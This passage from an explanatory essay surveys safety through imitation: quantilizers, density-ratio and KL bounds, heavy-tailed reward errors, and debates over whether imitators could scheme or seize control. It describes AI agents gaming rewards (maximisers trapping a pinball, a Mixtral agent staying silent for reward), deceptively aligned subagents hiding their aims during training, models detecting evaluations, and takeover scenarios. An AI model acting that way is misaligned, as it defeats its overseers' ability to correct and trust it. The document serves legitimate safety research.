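A quantilizer with q = 0.5 does better than the traders, while one with q = 0.1 does worse. A designer who can't see the hidden costs can't tell which value is best, but can limit the damage. Plans inside the top fraction each become 1/q times as probable, because their total probability grows from q to 1. A plan on the boundary gets only the probability that is left over, and plans below it get none. So for every plan a,

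agent(a) ≤ base(a) / q

If hidden costs are never negative, we can multiply both sides by the cost of each plan and add up the results:

agent's average hidden cost ≤ base distribution's average hidden cost / q

The average hidden cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. In the trading example, it reaches the limit for all four values of q because the most profitable plan accounts for all of the hidden cost.

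Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most utility for a given limit on the worst-case hidden cost, if the designer knows only that hidden costs are never negative and that they average k under the base distribution. The worst case for any strategy is that all of the cost lies on the action whose probability the strategy has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is M, the average hidden cost is M × k, so limiting the worst case means limiting this factor. With the limit set at M, the best strategy is to make the highest-ranked actions M times as probable until the probabilities add up to 1, and to drop the rest, which is what a quantilizer with q = 1/M does.

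When q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the expert exactly, since the top fraction is the whole distribution and no density ratio exceeds 1. As q approaches zero, it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-utility action in the expert's support. At any q, the quantilizer never takes an action outside that support, where the expert's average harm gives no information about what might happen.

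A quantilizer needs a base distribution that it can sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post, suggests training a generative model on human behaviour, sampling several actions from it and returning the best. With N samples, the chance of returning a given action is at most N times its base probability. The post expresses doubt that this helps much, because the selection that makes the agent more capable also takes it further from behaviour that people trust. The method can also require many samples, about 1,000 to find an action from the top 0.1%. A commenter replies that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than an agent that isn't built on a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself.

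### When the guarantee is useful

The bound assumes that whatever the utility function omits can only be bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. Carey splits an action's true value into the explicit reward the agent receives and a hidden part. The demonstrations are adequate if the hidden part averages at least −k under the demonstrators' behaviour, which means the demonstrators may cause some harm that the reward doesn't capture, but not much on average.

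If the hidden part of an action can never be better than c, a quantilizer guarantees

average true value ≥ average explicit reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 1, q = 0.1 and c = 0, the hidden loss is at most 10. If hidden benefits of up to 5 are possible, the limit rises to 55. For example, suppose 90% of the demonstrators' behaviour has a hidden benefit of 5 and the other 10% has a hidden loss of 55. The average is −1, so the demonstrations are adequate. But if the harmful 10% ranks highest on the explicit reward, the quantilizer always does it and loses 55. Something like this could happen if factory workers sometimes stop the line for safety checks. The checks lower recorded output, so an agent that ranks shifts by output would skip the checks.

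Carey proves which strategy has the best guarantee in each of three cases:

| What the designer knows about the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It has a known upper limit but could be arbitrarily bad | A quantilizer |
| It has a known lower limit but could be arbitrarily good | Either exact imitation or maximising the explicit reward |
| It could be arbitrarily good or bad | Exact imitation |

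In the second case, a quantilizer with q below 1 never takes some of the demonstrators' actions, and those actions might provide all of the hidden benefit. Its worst-case hidden loss is therefore the same as a maximiser's, but it gets less explicit reward. In the third case, any departure from the demonstrators' behaviour makes some action more common and another less common. If the more common action has a huge hidden loss and the less common one a huge hidden benefit, the two could cancel out for the demonstrators but not for the agent.

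A quantilizer's guarantee is therefore most useful for limited tasks in which the demonstrators rarely do harm and the unmeasured benefits of their ordinary behaviour are small. If those benefits are large, only exact imitation is sure to preserve them.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, giving the agents an explicit reward that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, the true aim is to drive over a hill to the finish as quickly as possible, but the agents were rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, the aim is to move forward without falling, but they were rewarded for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the game score, and the true reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce and score indefinitely.

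The demonstrations were 901 human attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by explicit reward and trained a cloned policy on only the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. For comparison, Carey also trained a cloned policy on all the attempts and used reinforcement learning to train an agent to maximise the explicit reward.

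The maximising agents all found ways to score well while failing at the task. The Mountain Car agent stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the Hopper agent leaned forward and fell over, and the Video Pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximising agents in all three games.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the clone trained on every attempt, but those with larger q barely improved on the clone. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but if imitation counts as a baseline, this is true in only one of the three games.

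Video Pinball was also the only game where the theory's guarantee applied, because the hidden part of the true score could only be a penalty. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one, because it learns from a finite sample and its training is imperfect. That sample can be tiny, as the top 1% of the Video Pinball attempts is about four games. In Hopper, the attempts with the most forward lean also tended to have higher true scores, so ranking by lean itself selected better demonstrations.

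VIPER's designers also selected demonstrations by score, keeping the top 5% for control tasks. An agent that reproduced those episodes exactly would be a quantilizer with q = 0.05 relative to all the episodes. On average, it would cause at most 20 times as much of any harm that the score leaves out as the original program did.

### Density ratios under a likelihood reward

Carey doesn't work out the density ratios for a likelihood reward, but they follow from the formula for the sharpened distribution. Dividing the agent's probability for a trajectory by the expert's gives

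density ratio = p_E(τ)^(1/λ − 1) / Z

At λ = 1 the exponent is zero and Z is 1, so the ratio is 1 for every trajectory. The agent's average hidden cost then equals the expert's, whatever the hidden cost of each trajectory. The agent therefore has the same guarantee as exact imitation, the only guarantee in Carey's analysis that holds when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited.

For the expert who follows trajectories A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, other values of λ give these ratios:

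| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| approaching 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is below 1, the mode has the largest ratio, which is at most 1 divided by the mode's probability. The agent's hidden cost is at most 1.32 times the expert's at λ = 0.5, and at most twice the expert's if the agent always chooses the mode. The ratios for B and C are below 1, so sharpening reduces the hidden cost if it lies in the expert's rarer behaviour, but increases it if it lies in the expert's most common behaviour.

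When λ is above 1, rare trajectories have the largest ratios. If the expert also followed a disastrous fourth trajectory once in a million attempts, an agent at λ = 2 would follow it nearly 600 times as often.

A quantilizer gets more return for the same risk because it ranks behaviour by a utility function. Suppose an expert chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their returns are 4, 10 and 5. An agent that always chooses A, the mode, has a return of 4, and the largest ratio of its probabilities to the expert's is 2. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has the same largest ratio, but it chooses B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, for an average return of 8. A likelihood reward doesn't include a utility function for ranking behaviour, so unless the expert is close to Boltzmann-rational, the agent may take the extra risk without getting a higher return.

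Continuous actions raise a further difficulty. If an expert's action for a single joint follows a bell curve, then at λ = 0.5 the curve is narrower and its peak is 1.41 times as high. At λ = 0 the agent always takes the action at the peak. The expert takes that exact action with probability zero, as with any exact value of a continuous quantity, so the ratio of the agent's probability to the expert's is infinite. Carey makes this objection to all methods that choose one action by adding an imitation score to a reward. The infinite ratio exaggerates the danger where neighbouring actions have nearly the same effects, but in that case the similarity limits the danger, and the bound does not.

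### What happens over long tasks

Ratios multiply from step to step. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an agent at λ = 0.5 gets heads 69% of the time, so each head has a ratio of 1.15. Over 1,000 flips, the all-heads sequence has a ratio of about 10⁶². For an agent that always produces the mode, the ratio is about 10²²². Even if the expert caused a disaster only once in a trillion attempts, a limit of 10⁶² times that rate would allow the agent to cause one on every attempt.

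These figures are worst cases, since the agent at λ = 0.5 almost never gets 1,000 heads. But the agent can be dangerous even in typical runs. If a disaster happens whenever a run has at least 692 heads, the original coin causes one about once in a billion runs, and the agent causes one about half the time. A person who watched a few flips would see nothing wrong, because each flip looks close to normal.

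Limiting the ratio for the whole attempt allows an agent to sharpen a long task and keep the guarantee, as a quantilizer with likelihood as its utility function would. If it sampled from the most likely half of all coin sequences, it would average about 612 heads, and its hidden cost would be at most twice the expert's. If it sampled from the most likely 1%, it would average about 641 heads, and its hidden cost would be at most 100 times the expert's. Both averages are far below the 692 heads that are typical at λ = 0.5. An ordinary likelihood reward sets no such limit on the whole attempt.

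Quantilizing each step separately brings the problem back. At q = 0.9, the agent discards only the worst 10% of actions at each step, but after 100 steps its hidden cost is only guaranteed to stay within about 38,000 times the expert's. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves the multi-step result for reinforcement learning. If a base policy breaks a safety rule in at most a fraction ε of attempts, and a new policy never makes any action more than α times as probable as the base policy does, the new policy breaks the rule in at most a fraction ε × α^T of attempts, where T is the number of steps. The method estimates ε by running the base policy. For example, a thousand attempts without a violation show with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.3%. The method then adjusts the new policy at every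 step to keep it within the limit set by α.

With α = 1.01, the bound on violations grows by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound always becomes trivial if the task is long enough, and recommend it for short tasks. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also starts from a safe policy and controls risk by adjusting a limit on the likelihood ratio.

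### Why a limit on the average is weaker

Designers seldom limit density ratios directly. They more often penalise the KL divergence between the agent and a base policy, especially when training language models on human feedback. This divergence is the average log-ratio under the agent's policy, so it can be small even when a few ratios are enormous.

Suppose experts cause a disaster once in a million attempts, and an agent causes it once in 100 but otherwise behaves as they do. The agent makes the disaster 10,000 times as likely, but its KL divergence from the experts is only 0.08 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits). A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can have a divergence of 0.69 nats, over eight times as large, although it can't make any disaster more than twice as likely.

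*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places both measures in one family, the Rényi divergences. Each member has a number called its order, and a higher order gives more weight to large ratios. The KL divergence is the limit as the order approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio is the limit as the order approaches infinity. Since the divergence never falls as the order rises, capping every ratio at M also caps the KL divergence at ln M. Capping the KL divergence, however, does not cap the largest ratio.

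A KL limit provides some protection. With a limit of 0.1 nats, an agent can raise the frequency of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 1.2% of attempts, and with a limit of 1 nat, to about 9.5%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that a KL limit ensures reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly, is rare if the limit is small and the base policy rarely hacks.

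Designers usually add the divergence to the objective as a penalty with weight b. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best policy under this penalty. That policy multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/b) and then renormalises. With b = 1, if one action earns 10 more reward than another, its probability relative to the other grows about 22,000-fold. This growth has no fixed limit unless the reward is bounded. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by r, the relative probability of two actions can grow by a factor of at most exp(r/b).

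### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL penalty can fail when the reward has extreme errors. It treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed. Extreme values of a heavy-tailed quantity, such as financial returns, are rare but not exponentially rare.

The proof constructs an agent that behaves like the base policy except that it more often produces outcomes with a reward above some high threshold t. It produces them with probability c/t, and each is worth at least t, so they add about c or more to the average reward. The agent's divergence from the base policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the density ratio. For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

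For example, suppose the base policy exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and the designer of the agent sets c at 10:

| Threshold t | Base policy's probability | Agent's probability | KL divergence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 10⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10¹³ |

All three agents gain at least 10 in average reward. As the threshold rises, the agent seems to move closer to the base policy when measured by KL divergence, but the largest ratio grows 100 million-fold. A Rényi divergence of order 2 would show this change, since it rises from about 9 to 18 nats.

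Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the agent's reward rises without limit while its true utility is no better than the base policy's. If true utility has light tails, a tiny KL divergence from the base policy also prevents the agent from doing much worse than that policy. But by the same construction, if hidden harm is heavy-tailed, an agent with almost no divergence can cause an arbitrarily large average harm. Limiting every density ratio to M still keeps average harm at or below M times the base policy's, however heavy the tail.

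They also prove that weakening the KL penalty eventually raises true utility without limit if the error and true utility are independent, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit. To find out whether the tails are light in practice, they scored random and model-written text with two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing that an agent could exploit without a large KL divergence. In one calculation, using the best text from the search 1% of the time added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. They couldn't search every possible text, and they think that errors in real reward models probably depend on true utility.

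KL penalties do help in some experiments. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents trained on an ordinary learned reward performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model was trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Zhang, Li and their colleagues propose penalising a higher-order Rényi divergence instead of KL. They prove that this keeps the gain in reward finite under heavy tails, and in their experiments it brought the learned reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

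The heavy-tail construction doesn't work on a likelihood reward from discrete video codes or text, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. It becomes relevant if a designer adds a task reward or novelty bonus with no upper limit. A likelihood reward used alone has a different weakness, because small changes accumulate over many steps. The coin-flipping agent at λ = 0.5 has a KL divergence of about 18 nats from the original coin, although each flip contributes only 0.018.

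### When the base distribution is a model

The bounds so far compare an agent with the distribution it is trained to stay near. In practice that distribution is a model fitted to the expert's behaviour, which may give some probability to things the expert would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can undermine a KL limit even when the reward has no heavy tail.

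Training a model to predict an expert keeps KL(expert‖model) small. Safety would require KL(agent‖expert) to be small, which isn't guaranteed even if the agent stays close to the model. Suppose the expert never performs some harmful action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the model exactly will perform the action 1% of the time, so KL(agent‖expert) is infinite even though the agent's divergence from the model is zero.

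Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator whose predictions combine every computer program that could have produced the expert's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that imitates the expert, a slightly longer one does the same until some new event happens and then maximises reward. Recordings of the expert cannot rule out the longer program, because the event has never happened. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. An agent can therefore start maximising reward after the event with a total divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats. This total stays the same however long the agent continues, because the imitator soon assigns high probability to the new behaviour.

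More recordings help very little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complicated, but the proof shows that this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the base policy. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from the base policy in each conversation, at either 10 or 20 nats, instead of penalizing it.

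With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral predicted that it would continue, so the agent used much of its allowance on the first few silent turns and little afterwards. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat agents' in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

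Lengthening the conversations without raising the allowance didn't make silence less frequent, even though the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the total divergence over an attempt. A limit of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does at least once in about 22,000 conversations. They think it implausible that human teachers in the training data were silent anywhere near that often, so the agent had probably moved further from the humans than from the model.

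The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence was simple, but not because the best policies for this reward are generally simple, which is another step in the argument. Real language models also differ greatly from the idealised imitator. But the agent's silence closely resembles the motionless robot arms that VIPER's reward encouraged, since in both cases doing nothing makes further inaction easy to predict. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the sentiment reward gave the agent a reason to stay silent, and the model's predictions only kept the penalty for silence low. A likelihood reward with a low λ rewards predictability directly.

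A low limit on the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the model's helps with errors in the model. If the model gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, an agent at λ = 1 causes it once in a million attempts, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 100,000. But neither limit helps if the model wrongly gives a disaster a high probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy that keeps several plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, it gets 0. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as one of the models is correct, no action is more likely under the cautious policy than under the expert, so any limit on the agent's KL divergence or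 density ratio relative to this policy also holds relative to the expert. Requests for help become rare over time. However, nobody has a practical way to compute the policy exactly, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to approximate it with a small set of models where a catastrophe is possible.

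## Is a limit at the expert's level worth having?

Michael Cohen had earlier suggested asking people for help when a model is unsure, as part of a proposal that deliberately accepts the imitation ceiling. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (Cohen, 2019), Cohen asks whether large numbers of human-imitating programs could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. No program would be more skilled than the people it copied, but the programs could work much faster than people and in far greater numbers. Whether the ceiling is worth accepting depends on how much safety it provides and how much ability is lost.

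### A workforce of imitations

Cohen imagines recording groups of people who live in a house and take turns at a computer, typing responses to the text, pictures and video it shows them. A predictor learns how each group responds, and copies of it could then write code, monitor other computers or manage other copies.

In the discussion below the post, Cohen describes a version that keeps many candidate models of the people, weighted by how well each has predicted their actions so far. Before each action, the predictor estimates how much information it would gain from seeing what the people do. If the expected gain is above a threshold, ε, the people choose the action. Otherwise the predictor samples one from the weighted mixture of its models.

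The threshold limits the predictor's error. The expected gain is the average KL divergence of the candidate models from the mixture, with each model counted by its weight. No divergence is negative, so the true model's share can't exceed the whole. If its weight is w,

KL(people‖mixture) ≤ ε / w

With ε = 0.001 and w = 0.5, the divergence is at most 0.002. The mixture could still give a 0.2% probability to an action the people would never take, and the imitator would then take that action at least once in 86% of 1,000-step attempts. The case for safety therefore depends on the kind of errors a good imitator makes as well as the number.

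### Why a good imitation shouldn't cause extinction

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator's errors are very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would let humanity die out. A program that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a person, and training is meant to remove such differences. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs a careful argument for every step.

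In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe but disagrees with the paper's reason. People have never taken control of humanity because they have never been able to, so there is no historical evidence of what they would do with that ability. Barnett thinks imitators would be safe because they would be weak, and he doesn't think weakness is a good thing to rely on in the long run. Vasco Grilo replies that people usually gain power gradually and care less about extra wealth once they are rich, so an imitator would stop far short of control. Barnett doubts this, and expects that many people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent if they could. Geoffrey Miller adds that some people do want humanity to die out, so it matters whom the program imitates.

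These objections apply even to a perfect copy. An agent with λ = 1 causes no more harm per attempt than its experts do, but only if it faces the situations they faced. Cohen's plan also involves far more attempts than people make. If one person in 100,000 would misuse some kind of access, a million imitations of randomly chosen people would include about ten that would misuse it.

### Planning without human limits

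Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could still cause a catastrophe. One comes from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019). Krueger argues that because people plan, a flexible model trained to imitate them should learn something close to their planning, but probably not identical to it. For example, a person may plan for a limited period, and the model may learn the planning without the limit. It might then pursue things that help with almost any long-term aim, such as resources and protection from interference.

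In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger says that superhuman planning is probably simpler to represent than human planning, which has shortcuts and restrictions. A neural network might learn that people plan before it learns how they fall short of ideal planners, and it could be dangerous in between.

Cohen answers that the data would rule out such a planner immediately. If people were planners of that kind, some would be trying to take over the world, and the recordings show nobody doing so. Krueger calls this a very good argument but is unsure how decisive it is, because a neural network may not discard bad explanations as cleanly as an ideal predictor would. Cohen and Hutter add that the worry mixes up two kinds of competence, since fitting the recordings requires ordinary, sensible work towards a goal, while being dangerous requires seizing every available resource to make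 sure of success.

Krueger offers some reassurance too. Small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and designers could choose models that are unable to plan.

Cohen's answer is convincing for an agent that has to match the recordings. But a designer who wants to surpass the expert may want what Krueger fears. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, an agent trained with a low λ pursues the expert's hidden reward with fewer of the expert's lapses. Because the designer wants to remove some human limits, a mismatch with the recordings no longer counts as an error.

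The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a different route to disaster, in which a language model treats its own output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can't write a plan for taking over the world that would work, so a model that imitates them can't either. At most, it would describe the takeover in outline. Like Barnett's case for safety, this reply depends on the model being no more capable than people.

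### Goals inside a predictor

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions, would need goals, although people who proposed them often said otherwise. Yudkowsky writes that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose which information to gather and which methods to try. A process powerful enough to choose well may have effects that nobody intended. Natural selection, for instance, favoured only reproduction, yet it produced people with aims of their own.

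Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. Predicting people well may require some part of the program, which they call a subagent, to decide what to pay attention to. The subagent aims to predict accurately, and it might try to do so by taking control of the world's computers.

They reply that the subagent could learn either of two models of its own choices. In the narrow model, its choices affect only the calculation that produces the next prediction. In the broader one, they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. During training, the subagent's choices never visibly affect anything outside the calculation before the prediction is finished. The narrow model therefore explains all of the subagent's experience and is simpler, and a subagent that used it would have no reason to look for a way out of the calculation.

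Cohen and Hutter argue that the wider model is always more complicated, even though a program that predicts people already needs to know a great deal about Earth, including its computers. To choose actions, the subagent would also need to know what would happen if it chose differently. That requires a rule that connects each possible choice to a change in one particular machine, and facts about the world don't supply that rule.

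In 2023, Yudkowsky made a shorter argument aimed directly at imitators. He argued that if you can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, then "somewhere inside you is the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may have this ability, but point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. Suppose an imitator works out how a person would use emails and a bank account to get computers manufactured. Its planning routine produces a list of steps, but doing so doesn't send any emails. To take over the imitator, the routine would have to plan what to write into the memory of the computer it runs on, and imitating people doesn't require such a plan.

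An imitator can contain a planner that does not control the imitator's behavior. This is less reassuring if a designer later connects the planner to a new goal, such as a task reward.

### Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model has aims of its own but behaves well during training so that training won't change them. It pursues them only after deployment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, mainly for reinforcement learning, though Hubinger considers it relevant to machine learning in general.

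In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitation, a subagent inside the network realises that it is in training. It outputs whatever a human would do, avoids being changed, and waits. Its outputs during training match an honest imitator's, so the recordings can't be used to tell the two apart. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues say only that this might happen, not that it is the more likely outcome.

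Their first reply is that the subagent would need beliefs that prediction doesn't require. It would have to expect to exist after the next training update and believe that its later outputs will affect the world. It would also need some idea of which part of the network it is, which a planner can work well without.

Some AI systems seem to learn about their own situation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (LawZero, 2026) cites research in which systems detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. But Cohen and colleagues describe today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty that keeps them close to a predictor, rather than as pure imitators. Evidence from these models therefore doesn't settle what a pure imitator would learn.

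Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. The network must contain a part that predicts what a human would do, and during training the subagent is useful only for passing on that prediction. A component that always passed it on would work equally well, so training should simplify the subagent into such a component or reuse its parameters to improve prediction. Even if the same parameters serve both the subagent and prediction, the subagent's unused ability should fade. They compare this with a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of songs, and then trains only on pictures.

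A simple model shows how the subagent could survive. Suppose it controls a switch, g, between human imitation and its own plan. The recorded action has probability h under the imitation and u under the plan, so the network gives it a probability of gh + (1 − g)u. If g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the strength with which training pushes on z is

g(1 − g)(h − u) / [gh + (1 − g)u]

With h = 0.6 and u = 0.1, this is 0.36 when z is 0 and the switch is halfway. When z is 10 and the subagent cooperates almost completely, the value is only 0.00004. So training may put almost no pressure to change on a subagent that always cooperates. Other common features of training, such as a penalty on large parameters, could still erode it. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

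### Explanations with very little weight

Paul Christiano makes a stranger argument, though he considers it only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build. A very powerful predictor would evaluate many explanations of its data. In one, intelligent beings in another universe pick our world at random from the worlds that matter and broadcast the data, hoping that some predictor is modeling exactly those data. If a predictor gave this explanation enough weight, the beings could insert a well-timed error that served their interests.

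Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary. If the beings choose from some set of important worlds, the predictor can suppose that its data came straight from that set. The explanation that includes the beings is longer, so it starts with much less weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the longer explanation were better, we should believe it about our own lives.

Giving an explanation a tiny weight protects an imitator that acts on each explanation in proportion to its weight, but it gives less protection to an agent seeking reward. For example, the proof by Cohen and colleagues uses programs that copy the expert until something new happens and then maximise reward. A pure imitator would rarely follow such a program, but an agent with its own reward could deliberately bring about the new event. Cohen can therefore trust imitation and, without contradiction, join colleagues in warning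 that a KL limit is unreliable when the base policy is a learned predictor.

The same distinction matters for agents trained on a likelihood reward. Only the frozen model of the expert is an imitator in Cohen and Hutter's sense. The agent learns by reinforcement learning and sees what its actions do to its environment, so it has a reason to model those effects. At λ = 1 its best policy is still to copy the expert, but the claim that a subagent would never learn about the outside world doesn't apply to it. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods as the real danger.

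### What an imitation can't do

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers a designer who asks a language model for a good person's plan. A single sample is about as safe as a person's plan and no more powerful, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for an extremely capable person's plan can raise the result to the level of the best humans. To get a better plan than that, the designer has to draw many samples and keep the best. That sample may come from an imagined scientist better than any who exists, or from an imagined AI that is only pretending to be a good scientist.

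If one sample in 10,000 comes from the deceptive AI and its plan always looks best, a designer who keeps the best of 1,000 samples will choose that plan 9.5% of the time. Jermyn also suspects that training a larger model for longer would increase ability more efficiently than drawing so many samples.

A commenter suggests improving the model gradually by retraining it on its own outputs, so that its representation of good research improves over time. Jermyn thinks this is better than asking for superhuman work directly, but says a smooth path that starts from an ordinary person could still end at a dangerous model.

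An imitator can also gain from speed alone. A commenter on Krueger's post notes that an imitation of a person could think extremely fast if it had enough computing power, but wouldn't be qualitatively superintelligent. A thousand fast copies of a competent engineer could clear a large backlog of ordinary work. They might still fail at a design that needs an idea no engineer has had, unless a real engineer would have reached it by thinking for longer.

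Another commenter, in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, compares an imitator with an agent that plans for itself, when each has to persuade a particular person to open an email. The planning agent can model that person directly, while the imitator models a human trainer's picture of that person and so inherits the trainer's misunderstandings. Cohen agrees that the planner would do better, but thinks the more important question is whether careful developers could build useful imitators before careless ones build an agent able to take over the world. Such an agent would also need a good model of how people think, so Cohen expects modelling people to be the bottleneck for both. The commenter is less confident, because a dangerous agent may only need to know that people would oppose it, while a safe imitator has to get their values right.

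Steven Byrnes makes a deeper objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). After 20 years in a new career, a person has ideas and skills they didn't have at the start. An imitator can copy what the person does at one stage, but Byrnes argues it can't copy the process of getting better. Suppose a network learns to imitate a game-playing program that improves over a million rounds by repeatedly changing its own weights. The imitator's weights are fixed once its training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes without changing its own weights.

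Byrnes also imagines giving several linear algebra textbooks to a language model whose training data include nothing about the subject, and asking it to develop the ideas further. Byrnes predicts that it would fail however many notes it wrote, because each time it reread the notes, they would be as hard to understand as the textbooks. A human student doesn't have this problem, because studying changes the student's brain. Nobody has run this experiment. One commenter thinks that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that models may already know enough to automate much of AI research without learning whole new fields.

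Changing the weights during use and improving the notes with reinforcement learning both add an objective other than imitation, so Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers the whole system. For example, a car that learns to imitate careful drivers and then trains itself to shorten its journeys may stop driving carefully.

A defender of imitation can reply that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn as that person does, without any other objective. Byrnes accepts this for an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, but not for practical neural networks. The reply preserves the safety argument, but it requires a program that can imitate a person's development over years.

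### Surpassing the expert while staying close

An agent that outperforms its demonstrator must depart from behaviour that people know to be acceptable. The strictest safety guarantee would require that the agent never cause more of any possible harm, on average, than the expert does. Under that guarantee, the density ratio, which is the agent's probability of a behaviour divided by the expert's, could never exceed 1. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the ratio could never be below 1 either. The agent would have to copy the expert exactly, so it could not outperform the expert.

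Even a small improvement breaks the strict guarantee, but the loss can be small. If an expert makes a random slip on 1% of steps, it completes 37% of attempts at a 100-step task without a slip. An agent that reproduces only those attempts, in their usual proportions, never makes any trajectory more than 2.7 times as probable as the expert does. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 gives the same guarantee, and for many tasks the improvement would be worth the weaker guarantee. With 1,000 steps, the limit rises to about 23,000 times.

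The second figure probably overstates the danger. At each step, the agent takes the action that the expert takes 99% of the time, and someone who understood the task might find the flawless attempts entirely acceptable. But the designer also has to understand the task to know that the expert's other 1% of actions are mistakes.

A likelihood reward scores rare actions low, whether they are mistakes or good judgement by a minority of experts. Suppose that in doubtful weather 70% of pilots land and 30% turn back. As λ approaches zero, the agent always lands, which makes it less safe if the pilots who turned back had noticed a real danger.

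The limit also has a visible drawback, now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades. In mathematics, staying close to experts adds little safety to the result itself, because a computer can check a proof however unfamiliar its method is. The pilot's case is different because the way to test a new method of landing in bad weather is to land with it. A designer there has much more reason to accept an agent that is only as good as its experts.
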